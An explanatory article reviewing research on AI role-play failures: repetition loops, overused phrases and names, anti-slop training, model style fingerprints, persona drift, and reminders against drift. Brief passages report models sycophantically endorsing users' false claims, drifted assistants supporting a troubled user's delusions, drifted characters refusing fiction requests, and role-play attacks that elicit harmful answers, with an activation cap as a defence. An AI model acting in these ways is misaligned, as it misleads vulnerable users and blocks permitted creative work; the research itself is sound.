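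Drawing from all tokens doesn't solve the problem in practice, though. When Qwen3-4B drew from all tokens at a temperature of 0.6, it still looped until it ran out of space in 53 of 360 outputs. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens. With the developers' recommended settings, which discard unlikely tokens, the model did so in 59. A small chance of escaping a loop at each step is often not enough to end it within a few thousand tokens.

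All of these tests begin with a loop or with tasks that tend to cause one. Loops were much less common in ordinary prose. Chen and Wang counted a loop when a passage of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and the repeats together covered at least 60 tokens. Prose prompts produced loops in none of Qwen3-4B's outputs and 7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Prompts for structured text, such as tables, logs, lists and dialogue, produced them in 21% and 16%, respectively. A role-play chat resembles both, because it is prose but its replies tend to follow the same layout. However, the outputs in these tests were at most 3,000 tokens long and included no user replies, so the percentages are a poor guide to a chat of 200 messages.

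*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew larger and their training examples improved, but returned in models that write out their reasoning, whose training examples are full of backtracking and second thoughts. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes loops in which these models keep returning to the same idea in ways that methods for detecting repeated word sequences miss. In a role-play, for example, Radka might refuse the courier five times for the same reason in five different sentences, which a user would call repetition but a search for repeated passages would not find.

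### Counting stock phrases

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, set out to measure what users call slop. They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit, then counted its words and its two- and three-word phrases, leaving out small words such as "the". For each pattern p they calculated the ratio

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

where f_LLM is the pattern's frequency in the model's writing and f_human its frequency in human writing. The human frequencies of single words came from wordfreq, a library of word frequencies in general English. Those of phrases came from creative writing on Reddit and old books from Project Gutenberg. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, the highest ratios were as follows.

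| Pattern | Type | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | single word | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | single word | 3,833 |
| shimmered | single word | 2,882 |
| stammered | single word | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | phrase, without small words | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | phrase, without small words | 731 |
| said voice devoid | phrase, without small words | 693 |
| felt profound sense | phrase, without small words | 550 |

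The figure of 85,513 for "Elara" is the ratio of Gemma's rate of use to the human rate, not a count. If Gemma used the name 1,000 times per million words, for example, that ratio would mean people use it about 0.012 times per million, or about once in 85 million words. A frequency that low depends heavily on which texts are in the human sample. If the sample were 85 million words long, one more "Elara" would halve the ratio, and a single novel with a heroine of that name could reduce it to a few hundred, without any change in the model's writing.

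Estimates of how much models overuse a name depend heavily on the human text used for comparison. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small but current models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and OLMo families. "Elara" appeared 1,221 times per million words in these stories. It appeared 1.2 times per million in fiction from the web, a ratio of about 1,000, and 0.4 times per million in non-fiction from the web, a ratio of about 3,000. In 2,700 published novels the rate was 0.0 after rounding, so the ratio is at least 24,000, or undefined if the name never appeared. All three comparisons show that models use the name often and people rarely do, but the exact ratio means very little.

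The human baseline is also changing. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) cites a count of at least 62 books on Amazon connected with "Elara Voss", a name with no presence before language models. If researchers collect new "human" text from books like these, the ratio for "Elara" will fall even if no model improves.

The ratio of model use to human use can miss clichés as well as exaggerate them. Paech and colleagues compared 67 models and listed the twenty three-word phrases that most often ranked among a model's most overused. A phrase describing a voice as barely a whisper came first, ranking among the most overused for 68.7% of the models, but no phrase on the list mentioned shivers or spines. One possible reason is that people also write about shivers and spines often, which keeps the ratio low. Readers can still tire of a phrase that human authors overuse too. For single words, the ratio can exaggerate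 overuse, because fiction naturally contains more stammering than general English does. "Flickered" was among the most overused words for 98.5% of the models, and some of that excess would probably disappear if the comparison were with novels.

Plain counts are closer to what a user notices. Mistral Small 3.1 produced 102 instances of "eyes never leaving" and 62 of the barely whispering voice across 96 writing prompts. Anyone who reads the model's output for an evening will see both, and doesn't need a human baseline to find them irritating.

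### Removing the phrases

Having found the overused phrases, Paech and colleagues built two ways to suppress them. Their sampler deals with a weakness of simple bans on tokens. A model might write "catatonic" as the two tokens "cat" and "atonic", so a ban on the first token also rules out every other word that starts with it. The Antislop sampler waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared, goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

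p_new = p_old · 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.

The adjustable strength lets a banned phrase through when the text needs it. In the researchers' example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banned list with a strength of 0.2. The model starts to write "The art of Tapestry", with a probability of 0.99 for the last word and 0.0005 for the next best candidate, "Mural". The sampler multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻², which leaves 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely, and the sampler also applies a min-p rule, which here discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one. Only "Tapestry" remains, so the sampler writes it anyway.

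At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern from Gemma's stories, even with 8,000 patterns on the list, and the stories scored slightly higher for quality than the unmodified model's. But in worst-case tests, it cut generation speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with a list of 8,000.

They also developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains the model so that it no longer needs the slow sampler. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example containing the text so far (e.g. "Once upon a time, Princess"), the rejected token (e.g. "Elara") and several acceptable alternatives (e.g. "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde"). Training raises the logits of the alternatives, which are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and lowers the logit of "Elara" until each alternative leads by a set margin m. If an alternative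 leads by Δ, the weight on further change is (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. With the default margin of 2, an alternative that is behind gets full weight, one that leads by 1 gets half, and one that leads by 2 or more gets none. Two penalties keep the logits near their original values, loosely for the tokens in the example and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary.

Without these restraints, training a model to avoid stock phrases can make it loop. When the researchers raised the margin so far that training effectively never eased off, Gemma's writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and its output broke down into repetitions of single words.

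They compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model to favour one answer over another, and used the same examples for both. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 12B with banned lists of different lengths.

| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
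| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the banned patterns and did far less damage. It worked about as well on Mistral Small, where it removed 89% of a list of 1,000 banned patterns. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so the researchers trained only its final layer and removed 66%.

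The quality scores need some caution because they come from other language models, GPT-5 for the short pieces and Claude Sonnet 4 for the long ones. The instructions for scoring the short pieces concentrate on grammar, formatting, coherence and repetition, so a steady score mainly shows that the training did not damage the model's prose. It does not show whether readers find the stories fresher, and the researchers ask for a replication with human raters.

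The other limitation is that the percentages count only patterns on the list. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested a larger Gemma that had undergone FTPO. It used the banned names less but replaced them with new favourites. When they also told it to avoid its 20 most frequent names, it called 51 characters Fitzwilliam. The Antislop software can run a second round to catch such replacements, but the published configuration for the 2,000-pattern list adds nothing after the first. The training had some wider benefit, halving the model's reliance on its favourite openings for English sentences, but it did not reduce the use of its favourite Spanish opening.

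### Does each model have its own voice?

Users often claim they can recognise a model by its style. Even if several dozen models share clichés such as "whisper" and "flicker", they can use them at different rates. Paech and colleagues found that lists of overused phrases were similar within a family of models and differed between families. *The Ghost Couple* reports differences in characters' names too: GPT models tend to produce Elara Voss with a changing partner, while Claude tends to produce Elena and Marcus as a pair.

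In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could tell which model had written a text. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chat models, versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek that were current around the end of 2024, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For four small open-weight models, the figure was 96.3%.

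They then altered the texts to find out which features made the models identifiable. With the words of each answer in random order, a classifier still identified 88.9% of the chat models' texts. Much of a model's voice therefore lies in its word choice. But the classifier also identified 91.4% of the texts after another model had paraphrased them, and 91.8% after translation into Chinese, so some of the voice must lie in what a model mentions. Only summarizing the texts made the models much harder to identify, with accuracy at 58.1%.

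The researchers also found that outputs from one model with different sampling settings were almost impossible to tell apart, so a role-play user who wants a new voice will probably need to change the model rather than the sampling settings. A model trained on another model's text picked up that model's style, and a hobbyist who fine-tunes on another model's chats can expect the same. When the researchers trained two copies of the same Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

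These results make the users' claim plausible without proving it. A classifier trained on 10,000 examples may detect patterns that no reader would. The texts were also mostly assistant answers, in which an opening such as "Certainly!" or a particular style of list can help identify the model, and Radka's lines contain neither. Telling related models apart was much harder. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A user's claim that "this sounds like Claude" is therefore more believable than a claim about which size of Qwen wrote a reply. Users could test themselves with SwipeModelRoulette, the extension that picks a model at random for each swipe, by writing down a guess before checking which model wrote the reply.

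### Does preference training narrow variety?

Many researchers think the sameness comes from preference training. Both the *Antislop* paper and Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that a model trained this way gave less varied output than one trained only on examples of good answers. A possible explanation, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues take from Zhang and colleagues, is that the people who rate answers prefer familiar wording. If raters choose familiar wording even slightly more often, the model learns to use it nearly always.

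The *Antislop* experiments suggest that the training method, and not only raters' taste, can narrow a model's vocabulary. No human rater chose the preferred tokens, and the training examples included several preferred alternatives to each cliché. DPO still reduced the variety of Gemma's vocabulary by up to 26%, while FTPO, using the same examples, reduced it by 5% at most.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in the training data. Of their 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and about half had a lighthouse. They searched the data behind OLMo 3, which its developer publishes, and found nearly 79,000 stories in the post-training material. Fewer than 4% of these contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the stage where the model learns from examples, 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9%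 in the final stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own answers.

This pattern fits the idea that the later stages are responsible, but the training stories alone can't explain the result. "Elias" appeared about 53 times per million words in them and 2,428 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote, so something in training made the name much more common. Hamilton and Mimno suspect, but have not tested, that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the training stories, which leaves Elias and his lighthouse as the safe choice. If they are right, stock phrases and overly kind characters partly share a cause.

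Researchers disagree more about when models lose variety than about whether they do. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise a study by Liu in which learning from examples preserved variety and DPO then reduced it. But *Narrative Flattening*, by Li and colleagues, found that stories had already lost emotional variation after the first stage of post-training. Liu's study looked at answers to questions, while *Narrative Flattening* looked at the course of a story, so both may be right. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also cite work that attributes some of the loss to the fixed chat format in which models receive messages, and work that finds originality depends more on the prompt than on the model. The second finding would be good news for role-play, because a detailed card and a long history are a much richer prompt than "write a story".

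### Are newer models any better?

Mozo Quesada and colleagues generated nearly 45,000 stories between May and July 2026, using 20 versions of models including Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Ministral 3. In the main runs, each story had to include five given images or words in a fixed order, so the prompts gave the models more material than Hamilton and Mimno's test did. Even so, on average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters. Two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time.

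How often models reused names varied widely, and newer models did it too. The chance of a shared name was 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 9.1% for Gemma 3 27B, 17.7% for the reasoning version of Qwen 3.6 and 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Turning reasoning on did not reduce the repetition in any of the four model families where the researchers could compare. Real-world popularity does not fully explain which names the models favour. Leo is a common name for French babies, but it made up 0.7% of births and 16.6% of the models' characters in French.

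Researchers like to study names because they are easy to count, but names matter less in role-play than in stories that a model writes alone. Radka's card gives her name, the user names the courier, and the model names only the innkeeper and any other characters who appear. Sentence openings are probably a better guide to what a role-play user sees, and they repeat too. The typical model's most common opening accounted for roughly 3% to 4% of its story openings, and in the worst case the figure was 22%. None of these measurements comes from long role-play chats, where stock phrases and loops can reinforce each other.

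The models can produce other names. In one condition, the researchers had a model write its story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A random draw determined which set was used. The chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.8%.

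## Do characters lose their personality in long chats?

Role-play users say that a character fades when it starts to talk like the default assistant persona. After 150 messages on the road, Radka asks the courier whether he slept well. She suggests three ways to cross the river, explains the advantages of each and offers to help with anything else. In the tavern she would have wanted money for each of these answers. She still has her name and her sword, her character card is still part of every request, and nothing in the story has changed her.

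Researchers use the term "persona drift" both when a character fades into the default assistant and when the default assistant turns into something else, such as a companion who supports a troubled user's delusions. A finding about one does not establish the other. If training makes models tend strongly toward the assistant's manner, characters should drift toward it while the assistant stays the same. If models lose whatever persona they started with, both should drift.

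To show that a character has drifted, someone has to compare the character early and late in a chat. Many characters in the Moral RolePlay test are already too kind in their first scene, so their kindness isn't evidence of drift.

### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) made that comparison over dialogues longer than almost any people have with chatbots. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and six open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama-Nemotron families, with 4 to 49 billion parameters. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the conceited hunter Gaston and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The system prompt described the character in a paragraph and told the model to stay in character even if asked whether it was an AI.

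Every character then went through two kinds of dialogue, each 102 rounds long, where a round is one message from the user and one reply. In the first kind, an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, fears and favourite books. In the second, the messages were real requests people had sent to chatbots, such as for a shortbread recipe or a four-day itinerary for Lyon. The researchers ran each dialogue twice, with the messages in a different order each time. They also ran both kinds with no character assigned, to see what the plain assistant would do.

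To track the characters, the researchers asked the same test questions at different points in a dialogue. Generating a new hundred-round dialogue for every question would have cost far too much, so they generated each dialogue once and cut it at ten evenly spaced points (0, 11, 22, 34 and so on, up to the full 102 rounds). They then put the dialogue up to each cut in front of every test question, as if the question were the next message in the chat. Lestat, for example, answers "How can I kill my neighbor?" first as an opening message, then after 11 rounds, then after 22. The test questions never become part of the history, so they can't influence later answers.

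SillyTavern users could do much the same with the branch function. They would open branches from an early, a middle and a late message of one chat, send Radka the same line in each branch and swipe ten times.

Another language model rated every reply in the dialogues from 1 to 5 on the character's knowledge, on style and on whether the model playing the character stayed in the role. All three averages fell as the dialogues went on. The rating model also estimated five broad personality traits, such as agreeableness and extraversion, from each character's answers to interview questions. Over time, these estimates moved away from the character's known profile and towards that of the role-playing model with no character assigned.

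The characters' vocabulary also became more like the plain assistant's. The researchers used a data-mining program to find groups of words that distinguished a character's answers from the assistant's. For Gaston on Gemini, the character's words included "magnificent", while the assistant's included phrases like "as an AI". As the dialogues grew longer, the characters' words became rarer and the assistant's more common. With the full dialogue history in place, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns than at the start.

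The characters therefore became more like the assistant, as users say they do, rather than behaving randomly. In one of the researchers' examples, Gemma 3 27B plays Mary Sibley, a vengeful woman involved in witchcraft, and is asked how to stage a massacre for a television show. With no earlier conversation, it talks about silence and the lingering smell of blood. After 102 rounds, it refuses to help, "even for a fictional TV show".

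The characters' personalities weakened even though their descriptions and the whole conversation were still in the context. The longest dialogues were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, which fit within every model's context window. On home computers, contexts are typically shorter and the early scenes drop out, which could also weaken a character. Users there can check whether Radka's first scenes are still in the prompt before they blame the model.

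Larger models lost less of the character than smaller ones, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

The ratings of the characters' replies also fell faster when the user asked for recipes and travel plans than when the user asked about the character, even in dialogues with the same number of tokens. Unlike a request for a shortbread recipe, a question about Lestat's childhood gives the model a reason to write like Lestat, and the reply adds another example of his voice to the chat history. On questions about the character's past and skills, however, the decline was about equal after both kinds of dialogue.

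Neither kind is a continuing story. The interviewer asks the vampire how he spends his weekends, but no event leads to another, and the user doesn't play a character. A story might preserve a character better, because each turn gives the character something fitting to do. It might also do worse, because a courier who is polite for a hundred messages gives Radka a reason to be polite back. All eight characters were also well known. A model's training data probably included a good deal about Lestat that it can draw on, but its only information about Radka comes from her card and the chat.

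The scores depend on how well the judge rates characters. One of the researchers rated 250 of the same items by hand and compared the results using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. On the questions about a character's past and skills, the two raters had to choose the better of two answers and agreed 72% of the time. If chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.22 / 0.5 = 0.44, which is the figure that the researchers report. Overall kappa was 0.65, usually considered substantial. It was 0.96 for spotting refusals but only 0.12 for general instructions that had nothing to do with the character, where both answers were often equally good. For the replies in the dialogues, judge and human gave the same rating 64% of the time and came within one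 point of each other 94% of the time.

That is good enough to trust a steady fall in an average, but not a small difference between two characters. The word counts, which don't rely on a judge, also show the drift towards the assistant.

### Does the model stop attending to the card?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Li and colleagues of *Narrative Flattening*, reported an early experiment on drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt. One copy might have to answer everything in French while the other had to be very happy. Afterward, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the message to the first copy with a test question and checked the new answer. Short programs scored the answers, for example by computing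 the probability that a reply was in French, so no judge was involved.

Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its own system prompt less and less, with a clear decline within the eight rounds. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5. Both models are now very old, and only one of the five categories of instruction concerned the model's character. The others covered things like language and answer format. The paper was originally called *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, and the later title, which has "instruction" in place of "persona", describes the experiment better. The experiment doesn't show whether a model that stops following an instruction to write in French would also stop playing a mercenary. *Persistent Personas?* comes closer to answering that question.

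Li and colleagues also proposed a cause. To choose the next token, a model assigns a weight to every token already in the context, and in each of its many attention heads these weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = α_(t,1) + α_(t,2) + … + α_(t,n)

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and α_(t,i) is the weight on its i-th token at step t. If all tokens received equal weight, a card of 500 tokens would get 10% of the attention in a context of 5,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 50,000.

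The measured share did fall, but the pattern differed from simple dilution, which would lower it a little with every token. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2, followed over 12 conversations, the share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers suggest that the partner's messages cause the drops by bringing in material the model would not have written itself. They support this with a simplified mathematical model in which a system's own output stays within a narrow region around the prompt and outside text widens that region.

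The researchers claim only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it faded together. They then raised the prompt's share of attention artificially, from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2. Llama 2 then followed its instructions better but did worse on a general knowledge test. This shows that extra attention to a prompt can strengthen its effect, but it doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, since extra attention could help even if something else had weakened the prompt's effect.

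### Characters that take after their partner

Li and colleagues also noticed that, in the same conversations, each copy not only lost its own instruction but gradually began to follow its partner's. A character might therefore take on the user's voice as well as the assistant's. If the courier speaks in long, earnest paragraphs about his feelings, Radka may start to do so too.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, treat this mirroring, which they call echoing, as a separate failure that accompanies drift. They simulated clients with detailed personas who talked to an adviser, and asked each client the same questions about its concerns, emotions and motives before and during the conversation. They converted the answers into vectors E and computed

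drift = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(later answer))

which is 0 when the two answers point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

Luo and Laban changed only the labels on the conversation history, not the persona. Before each reply, a program marked every earlier message as coming from either the model or its partner. Compared with an ordinary labelled transcript, this reduced drift on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus, and human checkers found no remaining echoing. The result suggests that some drift comes from models losing track of who said what. SillyTavern users whose characters keep borrowing the courier's opinions might check the template that arranges the prompt before they rewrite the character card. However, Luo and Laban tested 20-message conversations between two models and did not test a role-play frontend.

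Some models seem to copy their partner more readily than others. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies were similar in meaning and style whatever the topic, and each model had its own pattern, which they call an attractor. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's attractor, but by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku moved little and passed on its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily.

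These models were given a side to argue, not a character to play, and the regions also appeared when they had no side. The study is therefore weak evidence about Radka. It does show that the default differs between models. A faded Radka might comment on how well the conversation is going on one model, and might just make lists on another.

### Assistants that turn into something else

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied drift in the other direction using the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are long lists of numbers that a model computes as it writes. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to ghost and hive mind. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. A language model filtered out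 the answers that did not take on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector for each role. They computed another vector for the model answering as itself.

The main way in which the roles differed was almost the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, with the default assistant close to the edge, and ghosts, bards and sea monsters were at the other. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as

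a = (average for the default assistant) − (average for all fully played roles)

The further a reply's activations lie along this direction, the more the model is in its assistant mode.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the models' activations along it during writing. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally said it was Qwen. When they pushed it away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. When pushed harder, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

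Next they measured how far models drift from the assistant in ordinary conversations. Another language model played a human user with a short backstory, and each tested model had no system prompt, so it started as the assistant. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant throughout the coding and writing chats, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like chats and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same whichever of three models played the user.

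The user's latest message seems to explain this. From that message alone, the researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the model in assistant mode. Coding chats consist almost entirely of such requests, which is probably why they barely drift. Messages that revealed emotional distress, or that pressed the model to describe its own inner workings and experiences, moved it away from assistant mode. Requests to write in a particular voice did too, even though the writing chats as a whole did not drift.

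This kind of drift is less gradual than the name suggests. A model that has drifted far from its assistant persona may return to it as soon as someone asks for a recipe. Earlier messages still matter indirectly, because they influence what the user says next.

The practical messages that kept the models in the assistant persona resemble the ones under which Lestat and Gaston faded fastest. Practical requests may draw a model toward that persona, whatever character it was playing before, which would explain both results. If so, Radka fades more because the courier keeps asking her to plan the route than because the chat is long. But the characters in *Persistent Personas?* also faded, more slowly, in interviews where every question was about them, so practical requests can't be the only cause. Also, Lu and colleagues didn't give the models a character to play in the conversations where practical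 messages maintained the assistant persona.

Their remedy for drifting assistants could make matters worse for role-play users. It stops the activations from falling below a set level on the axis. When attackers asked the model to play a villain, this limit cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without harming scores on standard tests. A hosted model with the limit would probably also resist playing Radka, though the researchers did not test fiction. They mention that the same formula can impose an upper limit instead. In principle, that could keep a character from drifting towards the assistant, but it would not specify the character's personality, and the roles at the far end of the axis include ghosts and bards.

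### Reminding the model who it is

Many users fight drift by putting notes about the character back into the prompt near the latest message. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues tested a similar method on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models played students with moderate or severe attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about their day at school. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 14 messages from the student and 14 from the friend.

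After every four messages, four language models rated those messages on 18 symptoms from an established questionnaire, for a total score between 0 and 54. The raters did not see the persona's description. A student character that lost its personality would show fewer symptoms and score lower.

The researchers compared three kinds of help. The first repeated the full description, and the second was a two-sentence reminder to keep to the persona in the system prompt. For the third, a separate model read the latest four messages, worked out which symptoms were now too weak or too strong, and wrote a short correction for the next reply. They inserted the full description and the short reminder either at three fixed points or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting value. They inserted the corrections only when the score had moved too far. Each insertion stayed in the prompt for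 one reply.

| Help given | First score | Last score | Slower decline after the second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description, at fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, at fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

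Without help, models from 2026 lost almost three-quarters of the persona's visible symptoms in 28 messages. Every form of help slowed the loss, but none stopped it. The full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, and waiting for signs of drift before helping worked no better overall than helping on a fixed schedule. For the moderate personas, the short reminder had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that a generic reminder is too vague for subtle traits, which the model's tendency to please may override more easily.

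The percentages in the table apply only from the second rating on, when help could begin to have an effect. The unaided students had already lost about 8 of their eventual 20 points by then. Over the whole conversation, the specific corrections reduced the loss by about 60%, and the full description reduced it by about a third.

The best result may overstate how much the corrections helped, because the separate model wrote them from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. A human reader might have seen much less improvement in how convincing the students were. A lower score also may not always mean a weaker persona. Someone with ADHD who has finished describing a bad lesson may talk about something else, and judges who see only four messages will then record few symptoms. That would exaggerate the decline, although it should affect all the conditions in roughly the same way.

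For Radka, a full reminder would repeat her card. A specific correction would be something like "Radka has been helping for free since the river; she should bring up the debt and stop asking how he feels." Users who write such notes by hand do the separate model's task, and they have the advantage of knowing which traits matter to the story.

The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. The score rose by an average of 0.8 points in stretches of the conversation that included a full description and fell by 5.2 in stretches without one, although the second figure includes the steep early decline. In separate conversations, five reminders helped only slightly more than three. SillyTavern includes a closing instruction in every request, which is more often than the experiment gave reminders. Because the instruction doesn't accumulate in the history, it adds only its own length to each request,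 however long the chat gets.

The older experiment by Li and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared repeating the system prompt before the user's messages with their own method of raising attention, at settings that did about equal damage to the model's general knowledge. Raising attention worked better at the start of the conversation, and repetition worked better later on, which is when role-play users need it.

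In one real failure, an agent stopped speaking as its character when the character's description disappeared altogether. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received periodic automatic messages asking it to check for tasks. In February 2026, it answered a greeting by talking about Paul as somebody else. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated messages had worn the persona away. But the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the system prompt throughout, including an exact replay of the incident.

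The cause was a software fault that sent the description only at the start of a session, so later requests contained the conversation but not the description. When Fraile Navarro reproduced this, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, and it failed as often after one automatic message as after fifteen. Restoring the description fixed all ten sessions in which he tried it. When the test message followed a rich conversation with a human instead of automatic messages, the agent stayed Paul in all 20 sessions, even without the description. At least in this agent, a good conversation history can therefore maintain a character for a while.

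Fraile Navarro also found that a persona can be missing without anyone noticing. After the user objected, some of the agents went back to chatting normally. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 agents with a missing description answered as Paul, compared with all 17 whose description had never gone missing. Most of the rest said they were Claude, which was reasonable because their instructions no longer gave them another identity. SillyTavern sends the card every time, so this exact fault shouldn't occur there. It's still worth checking the raw prompt when a character changes suddenly, because ordinary drift is gradual.

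### Characters that turn into caricatures

Some users have the opposite complaint. In *Feedback on Context Over-indexing and Character Caricaturization in Roleplay Scenarios*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling a model that he or she is an F-16 pilot. For the next 50 messages, the model works words like "sortie", "Mach" and "radar" into almost every sentence. When the persona is a heart surgeon, the model constantly draws metaphors from the profession. The user found this funny at first but overwhelming by the tenth time.

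Here the model still portrays the trait but drops the rest of the character's personality. Radka would bring up payment when the courier asks for an escort, when he points out a constellation and when he tells her that his mother has died. Each reply is in character on its own, but the repetition makes her a caricature.

*CoMPosT* (2023), a study of how language models simulate people, defines a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates the persona's identifying features beyond what a sensible response to the situation calls for. Radka's haggling over the escort identifies her but suits the moment, so only her haggling over the constellation counts as exaggeration. The definition applies to a response to one scenario, but the pilot's complaint is about the same response coming back fifty times.

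None of the drift experiments above measures caricature over a long chat, and some of their scores might reward it. In *Persistent Personas?*, a reply earned full marks for style if it strongly reflected the character's personality in all aspects, so a Gaston who boasted about his muscles while giving a recipe could score well. The counts of characteristic words are more informative, because those words should have become more common if the characters had generally turned into caricatures, and they became rarer. But the counts are averaged over many characters and questions, so a single vampire who mentioned blood in every reply would hardly affect them.

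Leins and colleagues allowed for exaggeration, since their separate model could also tell a student to show fewer symptoms. But they report only total scores, so a student who overdid one symptom and dropped another could look stable.

Reminders could also cause caricature. A note at the end of every prompt that Radka wants payment makes the model more likely to mention money in every reply. A user could check for this by choosing scenes where money has no place, such as a funeral, and generating ten replies with the note and ten without it. If Radka asks for coins only when the note is there, the note is too strong.

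## Do characters give in to the user?

Role-play users complain that characters give in to anyone who keeps asking, and some of them call it sycophancy. For example, a character named Radka refuses to take a courier over the mountains for free. He asks again and mentions a sick sister, and she refuses less sharply. The third time he asks, she sighs, picks up her sword and agrees to take him without pay.

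Researchers usually use "sycophancy" more narrowly, to mean that a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A test for it therefore normally needs a false claim or a bad plan that the model ought to reject. Radka's surrender contains neither, since she makes a poor bargain but says nothing untrue. The reply is wrong only because, according to her card, she wants payment before she listens. A better name for this fault is in-character agreement, in which a character gives way to the user contrary to its description.

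A reply can have both faults. Suppose the courier says on the road, "You promised in the tavern to take me for nothing," although the chat history shows that Radka demanded money. If Radka answers, "So I did," she endorses a false claim and gives up her fee. The promise makes a good test because anyone can check it against the transcript. Many other facts in a story are less settled, since the user is one of its authors. If the courier says that the pass is free of snow in January, that may make it true in the story.

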